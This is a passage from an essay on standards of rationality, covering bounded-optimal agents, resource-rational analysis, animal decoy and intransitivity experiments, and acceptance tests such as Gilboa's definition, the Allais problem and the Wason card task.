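The evidence for the theory also raises a problem. We know that the icon is not the file because we know something about computers. Hoffman similarly relies on biologists' findings about evolution, and Felin and colleagues rely on facts about wavelengths and atoms. If human perception gives us only icons, it is hard to see how scientists discovered these things. Hoffman has replied that he needs only the abstract mathematics of natural selection, which makes no assumptions about physical objects. The mathematics may avoid the problem, but to apply it to human eyes, he still has to say something true about eyes and the creatures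 that had them.

### The same rule with different inputs

The tick and the experimenter have different information. In the Ponzo picture, one person compares lengths on the page and another compares lengths in the scene, and each could accept the other's answer once they realized they were answering different questions. None of these examples involves two correct rules of reasoning. The argument therefore establishes relativity of information, and it also shows that an observer can misjudge both what a system knows and which question it is answering.

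Felin and colleagues come closest to treating norms as relative when they quote a remark by their co-author Jan Koenderink that probability theory rests on belief in an all-seeing eye. A reasoner does need a list of possibilities to use probabilities, and the list depends on what the reasoner can tell apart. A creature that could distinguish only "acid" from "no acid" would have a list of two, and its probabilities for them should still add up to 1. If it gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, it would be making a mistake about its own two possibilities, and an observer could point this out without mentioning anything the creature can't perceive.

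An observer can also judge whether a system is trying to answer the right question. The viewers who missed the gorilla had a good excuse, because the experimenters had told them to count passes. A lifeguard who missed a drowning swimmer because she was counting beach balls could just as truthfully say that her attention was elsewhere. We would still blame her, by a standard she accepted when she took the job.

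## Judging a system against the best it could do

Unlike the tick at the membrane, the lifeguard could have done better. A fitted standard accounts for this difference and allows for limits on time and computing power as well as perception.

### From good enough to best possible

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the economists' picture of a person who lists every option, works out the probability and value of every outcome, and picks the best. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. In Simon's model, a person sets a target for what would be good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the target. She raises the target if good options are easy to find and lowers it if they aren't. Simon later named this satisficing, and he called the general approach bounded rationality.

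Other researchers kept the idea of a best choice but also counted the resources needed to find it. On their view, a person should stop gathering information when the next piece would take more resources to get than it is worth. Working out when to stop requires further calculation. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, points out that such models tend to bring back the problem they were meant to solve, because the calculations are still far too complex.

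The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian found a way round this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by looking for the best program instead of the best decision. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment:

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax over *l* ∈ *L*(*M*) of *V*(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*)

*M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *l* is one of them. Agent(*l*, *M*) is how *M* behaves after each possible series of perceptions when it runs *l*. *E* is the environment, *U* assigns a score to what happens there, and *V* is the expected (average) score. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest *V*, which is *l*ₒₚₜ.

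This formula already penalizes slow thinking. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that finds the perfect answer too late gets a low score. The machine doesn't have to work out that its program is the best one, because a designer or natural selection can search for the best program beforehand, though neither is sure to find it. Because the best program is usually very hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if running that program on a machine faster by some fixed factor would let it match the best program on all sufficiently hard problems.

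Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to human thinking in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). Slightly simplified, their formula is:

*h*ₒₚₜ = argmax over *h* ∈ *H*(*B*) of (𝔼[*u*(result)] − 𝔼[cost])

*B* is a brain, *H*(*B*) is the set of mental strategies it can carry out, and *h* is one of them. *u*(result) is the value of the result that *h* produces, and the cost is the value of the time and effort that *h* uses. 𝔼 is the expected value, given the environment and what the person knows at the start. The best strategy, *h*ₒₚₜ, is the one for which the expected value of *u*(result) minus the expected cost is largest.

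To use the formula, a researcher describes the problem people face and assumes which mental operations they can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the description of the problem or the assumed limits and tries again.

### Two looks at a catalogue

Berg and Gigerenzer adapt an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which a shopper with a long catalogue looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. They note that this can do as well as a full search, depending on how much the shopper's time is worth.

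Suppose the catalogue has eight items, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $90 to the shopper. She has to examine an item to learn its value. If she examines *k* items, the best of them is worth 90*k*/(*k* + 1) dollars on average.

| Items examined | Average value of the best | Net gain if each look costs $10 | Net gain if each look costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $35 | $44 |
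| 2 | $60 | $40 | $58 |
| 3 | $67.50 | $37.50 | $64.50 |
| 4 | $72 | $32 | $68 |
| 8 | $80 | $0 | $72 |

A full search always finds the best item. But when each look costs her $10 worth of time, the search uses up everything she gains, and the crude rule leaves her $40 better off. When a look costs only $1, the full search is best, and the crude rule leaves her $14 worse off.

The crude rule also makes her look inconsistent. Suppose she would prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* if she compared them directly. If *c* comes first in the catalogue and *b* last, she takes *b*, even though *a* is in the middle. If the publisher then moves *a* to the front and *c* to the back, she takes *a*. An economist who knows only what was in the catalogue, and ignores the order of the pages and the effort of turning them, will conclude that she prefers *b* to *a* and also *a* to *b*.

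But she could do better by satisficing, even at $10 a look. If she takes the first item worth at least $50, or the best of the eight if none is worth that much, she will gain about $47 on average and usually examine only two or three items. So the observer has to know whether she was able to use a target before he can say whether her two looks were the best she could do.

### Jays, bees and hummingbirds

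Biologists have tested whether animals choose as consistently as economists expect shoppers to. They test for transitivity and for independence from irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a worse option should not change anyone's preference between the existing options. The most striking violation is when an existing option becomes *more* popular after a worse one is added. Economists call this a failure of regularity and call the worse option a decoy. *Rational Choice Behavior* (Bateson, 2010) gives an example from a study of shoppers, who bought more large cans of an expensive brand of baked beans when smaller cans of the same brand, at a worse price for their size, were also available.

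In an experiment in Ontario, twelve semi-tame grey jays chose between raisins in two wire-mesh tubes. Grey jays store food for the winter, and these birds hid each load in the trees. The options were one raisin 28 centimetres inside a tube, two at 42 centimetres, or three at 56. The birds were presumably in more danger from predators the further in they went. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options. On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time, and two over three 82% of the time. If each option had a fixed value, they should have preferred one raisin to three at least as strongly, but they chose the single raisin only 48% of the time.

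Most of the jays did not have fully circular preferences. Only five of the twelve took the three raisins more often than the one, and the evidence that any one of those five had a real preference is weak. Some honeybees were more clearly intransitive. Bateson reports that Sharoni Shafir offered bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar, and that some bees preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

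Calling the jays inconsistent assumes that a raisin at a given depth is always worth the same to a jay, which may not be true. A jay that flies off with one raisin will soon be back at the same two tubes, so its time is worth more when one of them holds three raisins than when the better one holds two. In a model adapted from work by the biologist Alasdair Houston, a bird that maximises its rate of gain but sometimes picks the wrong option can make intransitive choices for this reason. The jays may instead have been using a rule of thumb, such as taking the safer food unless the other pile is much bigger. The experiment couldn't show which explanation is right, or whether the jays' choices were good for them.

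Bateson and two colleagues tested for decoy effects in rufous hummingbirds. One artificial flower held 20 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and another held 40 microlitres of 20% solution, so the total sugar was about the same. Adding a flower that was worse than the first in both volume and sweetness made the first more popular. Adding one worse than the second in both respects shifted the birds' relative preference towards the second. Bateson suggests that the birds ranked the flowers separately for volume and sweetness and favoured the one with the best ranks.

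### What the starlings had already eaten

A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to show that consistency matters only if the chooser's condition stays the same. They suspected that animal experiments often fail to meet this requirement. Unlike people, who can read a menu, a starling has to learn what each option offers by repeatedly eating from it. If one set of options provides more food than another, the bird will be less hungry when the test begins.

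In their experiment, starlings chose between a larger reward after a longer delay and a smaller one after a shorter delay. Both gave the same amount of food per second of delay, but the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between trials. Suppose the options were 5 units after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds. Each gives half a unit per second of delay, but with the wait between trials included, the first gives about 0.071 units per second and the second about 0.031. At different times, the researchers also trained each bird with one of two poor-value decoys. One decoy brought in more food, so training with it left the birds better fed.

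To separate the effect of the decoys from the effect of the food, the researchers compared the birds' preferences in three conditions:

| What differed between the two treatments | Preference for the larger reward |
|---|---|
| Amount of extra food, with no decoys | Stronger when the birds had eaten less (*p* < 0.01) |
| Which decoy was used, and so how much the birds ate | Apparently stronger when they had eaten less (*p* = 0.06) |
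| Which decoy was used, with extra food to make up the difference | No detectable difference (*p* = 0.68) |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. With only six birds in each of the two decoy groups, the last result is weak evidence that decoys have no effect. The first result is more informative because food alone changed the birds' preferences. When the researchers added or removed a decoy at the moment of choice without changing how much the birds had been eating, they found no significant change in preference. An observer who recorded only the options, and not the birds' hunger, would have called the starlings inconsistent.

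Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger may explain other results too. In an experiment with grey jays, birds first offered poor choices later took more risks to get three raisins instead of one. They had collected about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the other group, so they may have had more reason to take the risk.

In an earlier hummingbird experiment, the two main flowers gave the birds 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and the decoy gave 59.5. The birds visited the decoy about a fifth of the time. If they divided their other visits equally between the main flowers, the decoy would have reduced their intake from about 87 joules per second to 81. Their preference shifted toward the richer flower, perhaps because of this loss.

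This explanation works less well for Bateson's hummingbirds. Her two decoys contained about the same amount of sugar, so they should have made the birds about equally hungry, yet they shifted preferences in opposite directions. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger accounts for every case. Decoy effects also vary within a species. When starlings chose between food sources that differed in variability, Bateson (2002) found no overall failure of transitivity or regularity, but a third option did strengthen the birds' preference for their favourite over their second choice.

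### A chooser without a brain

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether these effects come from the way brains work. They tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food and grows veins towards what it finds. It avoids bright light, which damages it.

According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds first chose between food containing 3% oatmeal in the dark and food containing 5% oatmeal in bright light, and went to each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a third food with 1% oatmeal, also in the dark, few moulds chose it, but about 80% now went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports the effect in starved moulds. Hunger caused by training is unlikely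 to explain the shift, since the percentages are of moulds, not of repeated meals by the same mould.

Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, explain the result by how a mould chooses. A vein that carries more fluid grows thicker, which lets it carry even more. In their mathematical model, commitment to a food fades at a constant rate but grows faster the stronger it already is. If this feedback is weak, commitment stays spread across the foods. If it is very strong, whichever food gets an early lead may win, even if another is better. The best strength lies in between, and it rises with the number of foods. A mould whose feedback suits three foods may therefore choose badly between two.

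If the two original foods were equally good for the mould, this model would treat them alike, and a third food could not favour either. The model can explain the shift only if the 3% food in the dark was slightly better all along and feedback too strong for a choice between two foods had hidden the difference. The even split would then be the worse result, and the decoy would have helped. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, instead interpret the model as showing that the mould chooses well between two foods and goes wrong with three. Which interpretation is right depends on how strong the feedback is in a real mould.

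The observer also treats the mould as having to pick one food, but Beekman and Latty point out that it can spread over several at once. If it finds a better food while feeding, it can send part of itself there without leaving the first. They add that an organism would need almost complete information about its surroundings to give each food a fixed value, and few if any organisms have that.

Ants choosing a new nest also use feedback, because those that find a good site lead others to it. Nicolis and colleagues think the ants' feedback is weaker than the mould's, which would explain why colonies have kept the same preferences when experimenters added an option. Individual ants do change their preferences when there is a decoy, so an observer could find inconsistent preferences in the ants but not in their colony.

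### When the best strategy goes in a circle

The starlings' hunger and the slime mould's veins explain why their choices are inconsistent, but don't show that the inconsistency is useful. Houston, his fellow biologist John McNamara and their colleagues have built models in which the animal that does best makes intransitive choices. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes one from 2007. In this model, an animal trying to survive the winter can forage in three ways that provide equally nutritious food but differ in the chance of success and the risk from predators. When its reserves are neither full nor nearly empty, its best strategy includes intransitive choices.

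For a smaller example, suppose a bird will die overnight unless it finds one meal before dark. It has time for two attempts, choosing between the same two places each time. If it finds food on the first attempt, it can go safely to roost without making the second.

| Place | Finds food and survives | Finds nothing and survives | Killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Orchard | 50% | 35% | 15% |
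| Field | 75% | 5% | 20% |

On its second attempt, the bird should go wherever it has the better chance of finding food and surviving. Its overall chance of survival is therefore the chance of finding food on the first attempt, plus the chance of finding nothing on the first multiplied by the chance of success on the second.

- With the hedge and the orchard available, starting at the hedge gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 62.5%, and starting in the orchard gives 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 67.5%.
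- With the orchard and the field, starting in the orchard gives 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 76.25%, and starting in the field gives 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 78.75%.
- With the hedge and the field, starting at the hedge gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 81.25%, and starting in the field gives 78.75%.

So the bird should choose the orchard over the hedge, the field over the orchard, and the hedge over the field. The field is a good enough second chance that the bird can try the safe hedge first, but it shouldn't do so when the orchard is its only second chance.

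The bird's choices will look circular to an observer who records only the first choice in each pair, because he leaves out what the bird can do next. The circle disappears if he compares whole plans. Trying the hedge and then the field is better than trying the field twice, which is better than trying the orchard twice. Veit, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, also concludes from the 2007 model that we should judge the strategy rather than each choice on its own.

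In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston show that even an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity and independence. The food available now may vanish. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that the animal must decide whether to spend time on a poor food or ignore it in case a better one turns up. For some food values and some probabilities of foods appearing or vanishing, the best choices between pairs form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

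A decoy can also carry information. Berg and Gigerenzer note that if poor options tend to appear in hard times, an animal that sees one has reason to expect scarcity and may do well to change its choice between the other options. An experimenter who considers the decoy irrelevant may know that it doesn't predict future conditions, but the animal doesn't know this.

### Whether consistency binds an animal

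Alex Kacelnik, who distinguished the economists' meaning of rationality from the biologists', holds that the economists' axioms are still useful yardsticks even though animals and people violate them. Berg and Gigerenzer ask why anyone should measure behaviour against a rule that sensible behaviour can break. They call such rules "content-blind" because the rules apply in the same way whatever the options or the animal's goals.

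They also think consistency is too weak a standard. Someone who picks one item from {*a*, *b*, *c*} and another from {*c*, *d*, *e*} can't violate the economists' main consistency rule, because the two menus share only one item. An animal can also be worse off for satisfying a rule, and they cite Kacelnik's example of female ruffs, a kind of wading bird, which do worse when they keep the ratio of their choices between two options the same after a third appears.

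Davidson would have resisted giving up transitivity so easily. Veit quotes his comparison of preference with length. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, but we measure C as longer than A, we look for a mistake in the measurements. Davidson thought we should treat "prefers" the same way. The economist Paul Anand replied that a sports team may beat the second-best team and lose to a lower-ranked one whose style of play happens to work well against it, and nobody finds this strange. Anand argued that neither comparison shows what preferences must be like.

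The bird's chances of survival under each plan can be compared on a single scale, as lengths can. Its first choices are more like the results of matches, because the value of starting at the hedge depends on what else is available.

Veit thinks it is a mistake to look for one true theory of rationality that would tell us whether transitivity is required. Transitivity is a simplifying assumption that works well in some models and badly in others. He therefore thinks the question of whether the grey jays are irrational is ill-posed. He is right that the word "irrational" is too vague to settle much here. But we can still ask whether a jay would have stored more food or run less risk by using another rule that was no harder to follow, and that question has an answer even if nobody knows it yet.

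Checking for consistency can help answer such questions. Schuck-Paim and colleagues looked at hunger because a violation of the axioms needed an explanation. An observer learns less when there is no violation. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) mentions male fruit flies whose choices between females from ten inbred lines formed a perfect ranking. Bees, fish and slime moulds have also chosen transitively between pairs in some experiments. But according to the paper, transitive choices don't show that an animal is maximising anything, because choices between single items can't reveal whether it prefers more of a good thing to less.

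A simpler mind is not necessarily less consistent. Zilhão describes an experiment in which chimpanzees played a version of the ultimatum game. They nearly always made selfish offers and accepted almost anything above zero, which is the rational strategy in economic theory for players who want only food. Stanovich concluded from results like this that animals with simple minds may fit economists' models better than people do. He thinks the complexity of human minds makes it harder for us to conform.

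### When limits explain too much

The main objection to fitted standards is that an observer can keep adding limits until nothing counts as an error. Suppose the shopper looks at two items when each look costs her only $1. She seems to have wasted $14, but a generous observer might say that she finds catalogues so tiring that a look costs her $10. If this seems unlikely, he can say that her brain can run only one program, the one that looks at the first and last items. In the formula for bounded optimality, *L*(*M*) then has a single member, which is automatically the best, so every system would pass if judged this way.

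An observer can do the same thing by redescribing the options. Berg and Gigerenzer imagine someone who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and does the reverse on Tuesday. The choices are consistent if we treat an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as different goods; otherwise, we have to call a taste for variety irrational. We can't determine from the economists' axioms which description to use.

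Bateson writes that behavioural ecologists assume that animals ultimately maximise their fitness, and that this assumption is "not under test". When an animal's choices look irrational, she expects a fuller account of its ecology to show why they make sense. This approach can lead to discoveries, as it did with the starlings. But a biologist who works this way can't use the results as evidence that animals choose well, since no result would have changed her mind. Lieder and Griffiths's method carries a similar risk, because a researcher whose model fails may revise the limits until it fits.

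The best reply is that researchers can measure or change a limit separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues did this by giving starlings extra food without any decoys. If the birds' preferences had stayed the same, that would have been evidence against the hunger explanation.

Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues did something similar with people in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). When people estimate a number, their answers tend to stay too close to their first guess. If they stop adjusting because greater accuracy would not justify the extra time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. The researchers varied the two penalties independently and found both effects. Because they had set the penalties in advance, they could not choose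 them afterwards to fit the answers.

Separate tests can also rule out a limit. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), starlings preferred an option that gave them less food but signalled early whether food was coming, even though they couldn't use the information. To check whether the birds had failed to learn the odds, the researchers let them choose directly between the signals. The starlings chose the signal that always led to food over two signals that led to it half the time in 89% and 83% of trials. They chose the signal that never led to food over the same two in only 4% and 6%. They had learned the odds, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain their preference.

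Even when researchers find a limit inside an animal, that may not show the animal did its best. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports a decoy effect in a worm about a millimetre long. Given two attractive smells, the worms preferred the first about two to one. When the researchers added a third smell, which only about 10% of worms chose, the rest preferred the second to the first about two to one. The researchers traced the worms' inconsistent choices to the way one smell alters the response to another within single sensory neurons.

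This explains why the worms changed their preference. Whether it excuses them depends on whether we count those neurons as part of the machine or part of the program. If the neurons are fixed, the worms may have done as well as they could. But if evolution could easily have produced neurons without this interference, a better program was available. Nicolis and colleagues raise the same issue about slime moulds when they say the real question is why a system uses such strong feedback.

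An observer can also be wrong about how a limit affects choices. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) reports that monkeys chose between foods more consistently when hungry, though we might expect hunger to make them careless. One of the monkeys, Ada, made several circular choices after eating her fill. Well-fed animals may choose less consistently because a wrong choice does them little harm. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggested the same explanation for why their starlings favoured the larger reward less strongly when they had eaten more.

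For many of the other organisms, nobody has yet made the measurements that would settle the matter. Hemingway (2021) notes that researchers have found decoy effects in species from slime moulds to frogs and fish, but still have a poor understanding of the conditions that produce them. Helpful measurements would include how much risk a jay runs for each extra centimetre of tube, or how quickly a mould's veins thicken.

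Even after measuring an animal's limits, researchers must still decide which environment to use as *E* in the formula. In the laboratory, the starlings gave up food for useless information. The researchers calculated that the same preference would gain food wherever a bird could act on what it learned, for example by giving up a chase once it was clear that the prey would escape. If *E* is the laboratory, the birds fell short of a standard they could have met, since they knew the odds. If *E* is the wild, they may have met the standard, but confirming this would require finding out how often wild starlings get such information in time to use it.

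## Whether the system would accept the correction

Most people, unlike the starlings that gave up food for useless information, can say whether they regret a choice. An observer who thinks someone has reasoned badly can show them the rule and how they broke it, and see whether they change their answer. This is one way to apply an endorsed standard, under which a rule counts against someone only if they accept it.

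The economist Ken Binmore gives an easy case. When people must choose quickly between 96 × 69 cents and 87 × 78 cents, most take the first. Once they learn that the first comes to $66.24 and the second to $67.86, they want to switch. Cases where people see the analysis and stand by their choice are harder to judge.

### Gilboa's definition

In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Gilboa (2010) uses this test to define rationality. A way of behaving is rational for someone who sees an analysis of it and doesn't wish to change it. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) adds that behaviour is irrational for someone who would be embarrassed by the analysis. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested the word "embarrassed".

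The analysis can't include new facts, so a sensible bet doesn't become irrational when it loses. It must also be something the person could have worked out at the time, which means Gilboa's definition contains a fitted standard. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody has found a practical way to work out which, so people have no reason to be embarrassed about playing imperfectly. Binmore's hurried choosers may not have been irrational either, since they had no time to multiply.

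Gilboa expects most people to be embarrassed by framing effects, in which they answer the same problem differently when the wording changes. None of the students who showed such effects in his classes tried to defend their choices. But students may be reluctant to argue with their professor. Most of the people in Deborah Frisch's study insisted that the two versions of the problem were different.

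Suppose A and B make the same choices and break the same axiom. When a theorist explains the axiom, A understands it and wants to change her choices, but B doesn't understand it and sees no reason to change his. Under the definition, A was irrational and B was rational. Gilboa accepts this odd consequence and defends the definition by its usefulness. If people regret their choices once they understand a theory, it is worth teaching them the theory, but if they don't, theorists should change the theory. For that purpose it matters why B didn't want to change his choices. Someone who hasn't understood an axiom hasn't rejected it, and a better explanation might still persuade him.

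### Who accepts Savage's axiom?

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage later described them as lotteries with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

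Like many people, Savage preferred A to B and D to C. This broke his own sure-thing principle, under which a chooser should ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option she takes. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D. Without them, the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes A should also take C. Savage decided that he preferred C after all and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable, because only A offers certainty.

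Paul Slovic and Tversky tested other people's reactions in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people choices of this kind. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for it, those who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. Allais's pattern was still the most common. But the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have investigated whether such violations are mistakes, and they take two approaches. One, which Humphrey and Kruse advocate, resembles Slovic and Tversky's. In one such experiment, with 147 students and real payments, 60 students broke the principle at first and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 violators obeyed the principle. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading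 Allais's argument, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

If the experimenters had shown an argument only to the people who broke the principle, they would have seen about half accept the correction and might have concluded that these people had made a mistake. By that reasoning, over a third of the people who obeyed the principle had also made a mistake.

The other approach is to ask people, before they have broken any rules, which ones they want to follow. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six axioms of decision theory using coloured circles, and let subjects decide whether each axiom should determine their choices. Someone who picked transitivity, and chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. Subjects then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Finally, the researchers showed subjects where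 their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had picked, and let them change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

Subjects might have picked axioms to please the experimenters or to save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore mixed in six "control axioms" that reversed the real ones, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A. Subjects picked the real axioms about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time. Those who wanted to follow an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't. When subjects saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had picked, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%.

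This is good evidence that many people regard at least some of their violations as mistakes. The evidence is weaker for the axiom closest to Savage's principle, where 34% changed their choices and 16% dropped the axiom. Across all six axioms, subjects left just over a third of the conflicts unresolved, still saying they wanted to follow the rule they were breaking. Gilboa's definition doesn't handle these people well, because they accept the rule but seem unembarrassed about breaking it. Perhaps they liked the rule in the abstract and, like Allais, saw something special in the particular case.

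### Do better reasoners agree with the textbook?

Slovic and Tversky also proposed that the better people understand a sound principle, the more likely they are to accept it. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, describe how the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West built on this idea in the late 1990s. Stanovich and West suggested that if experts disagree about the right answer to a problem, we should see which answer people move towards as their understanding improves. They used general cognitive ability as a sign of understanding, and found that more able people gave the textbook answer more often on many tasks.

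They later found that ability makes no difference to some well-known biases, and stopped using it to choose between norms. Other results also suggest that having more ability or thinking longer is not the same as accepting a rule. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were *more* likely to revise their choices to fit an axiom. These participants may have seen that they were wrong or just deferred to the rule. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues have found that people who reconsider a first answer are often as likely to abandon a right one as a wrong one.

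People do sometimes recognise a better method. Suppose a light is randomly red 70% of the time and green 30%, and people have to guess the next colour. Many guess red about 70% of the time, which makes them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If they always guessed red, they would be right in 70%. Stanovich, in a commentary on Elqayam and Evans, cites a 2009 study in which people who matched the percentages rated always guessing the more common outcome as the better strategy once they heard it described. This correction is easy to accept because everyone wants to guess right more often.

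### Wason's four cards

Experts disagree about the correction for a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The logical answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. Elqayam and Evans report that only about 10% of people give this answer. Most choose A alone, or A and 3. Turning over the 3 seems pointless, since the rule allows any letter on the back.

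Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater replied in 1994 that people are choosing the most informative cards for judging whether 3s depend on As. They measured uncertainty in bits, using the formula *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible answers. The value of turning a card is the expected reduction in *H*.

Suppose the four cards come from a large pack in which 10% of cards have an A and 20% have a 3. Either every A has a 3 on the back, or the letters and numbers are unrelated, and both are equally likely at first, so *H* is 1 bit. Turning the A has a 40% chance of showing some other number, which settles the question and gains the whole bit. Otherwise it shows a 3, which raises the probability of the rule from 1/2 to 5/6 and gains 0.35 bits. The average gain is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.61 bits. The same method gives the other figures:

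| Card | Could it break the rule? | Gain if 10% have an A and 20% a 3 | Gain if 60% have an A and 70% a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.61 bits | 0.17 bits |
| G | No | 0.01 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 3 | No | 0.15 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 7 | Yes | 0.05 bits | 0.40 bits |

The popular cards, A and 3, are the best two to pick when As and 3s are rare, but the 7 is the best card when they are common. Picking A and 3 is a logical error, but it is still a good choice if both symbols are rare.

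Stanovich and West favoured logic because the most able subjects gave the logical answer, whereas Oaksford and Chater favoured information gain because it explained what most subjects did.

*From is to ought, and back* (Crupi and Girotto, 2014) defends the use of norms in psychology. Elqayam and Over (2016) report in *From Is to Ought* that Crupi and Girotto think disputes like this one are really about how a norm applies to the task. That seems right for the four cards. A logician can accept the table's figures for someone investigating a large pack, and Oaksford and Chater can accept that only the A and the 7 could break a rule about these four cards. They disagree about which question the subjects were answering, much as the viewers of the Ponzo picture did. To use the acceptance test, the experimenter would have to make the question clear before showing anyone their error.

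### White bears

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what colour the bears there were. One man said he didn't know. He had seen a black bear but no others, and each place had its own animals. When Luria asked what the words he had given him implied, the man replied that he might believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but he had never seen one himself and so couldn't say. A younger man who was listening then said that, going by Luria's words, the bears were white.

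Luria thought that people without schooling reasoned from experience and had not learned to reason from premises alone. The older man refused to take a stranger's premises for granted, but he did reason from a general rule. He held that nobody should say what distant bears are like without having seen them or heard from a reliable witness, and he concluded that he shouldn't say.

Elqayam and Evans describe the standard method for studying deduction, in which experimenters recruit people with no training in logic, tell them to assume that the information is true, and count any influence of their other beliefs as a bias. Schooling may teach people to go along with such instructions as well as to reason better. Luria offered the man a correction, and the man turned it down for a reason he could state, so he was rational by Gilboa's definition. The younger man's answer was also correct, because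 he was answering a question about what Luria's words implied.

### Cohen's argument

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show people to be irrational in their basic ability to reason. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence for any rule of good reasoning is people's intuitions about which particular inferences are sound.
2. To arrive at a norm, we adjust rules and intuitions until they agree. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up.
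3. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason has to rest on the same intuitions.
4. So this ability can't fall short of the norm. When people give wrong answers, they have had a lapse, misunderstood the question, fallen for an illusion or lacked some education, or else the experimenter has used the wrong norm.

The second step is Nelson Goodman's idea of reflective equilibrium. It resembles Gilboa's acceptance test, but Cohen asks what people's intuitions support in general, while Gilboa asks what one person will say after hearing an argument.

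Stupple and Ball (2014), in *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research*, repeat Stanovich and West's reply that random lapses would produce unrelated errors, whereas people who get one problem wrong tend to get others wrong. This refutes the claim that all errors are lapses of attention, but not Cohen's whole list, because someone who had never learned about probability would also make many related errors.

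Stich objects that people's rules and intuitions can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Many gamblers believe that after a run of black, a roulette wheel is "due" to land on red, and they may accept both the general rule and each bet that follows from it. Consulting only experts doesn't help, since Stich points out that they too "could end up endorsing a nutty set of rules".

Stich's gamblers are a problem for Gilboa as well. Some of them would give up their rule if someone explained that past spins don't affect the next one, and Gilboa can call them irrational. Others would keep following the rule, and he has to call them rational. We can still tell them that their rule doesn't help them win, but we would then be judging their success rather than what they accept.

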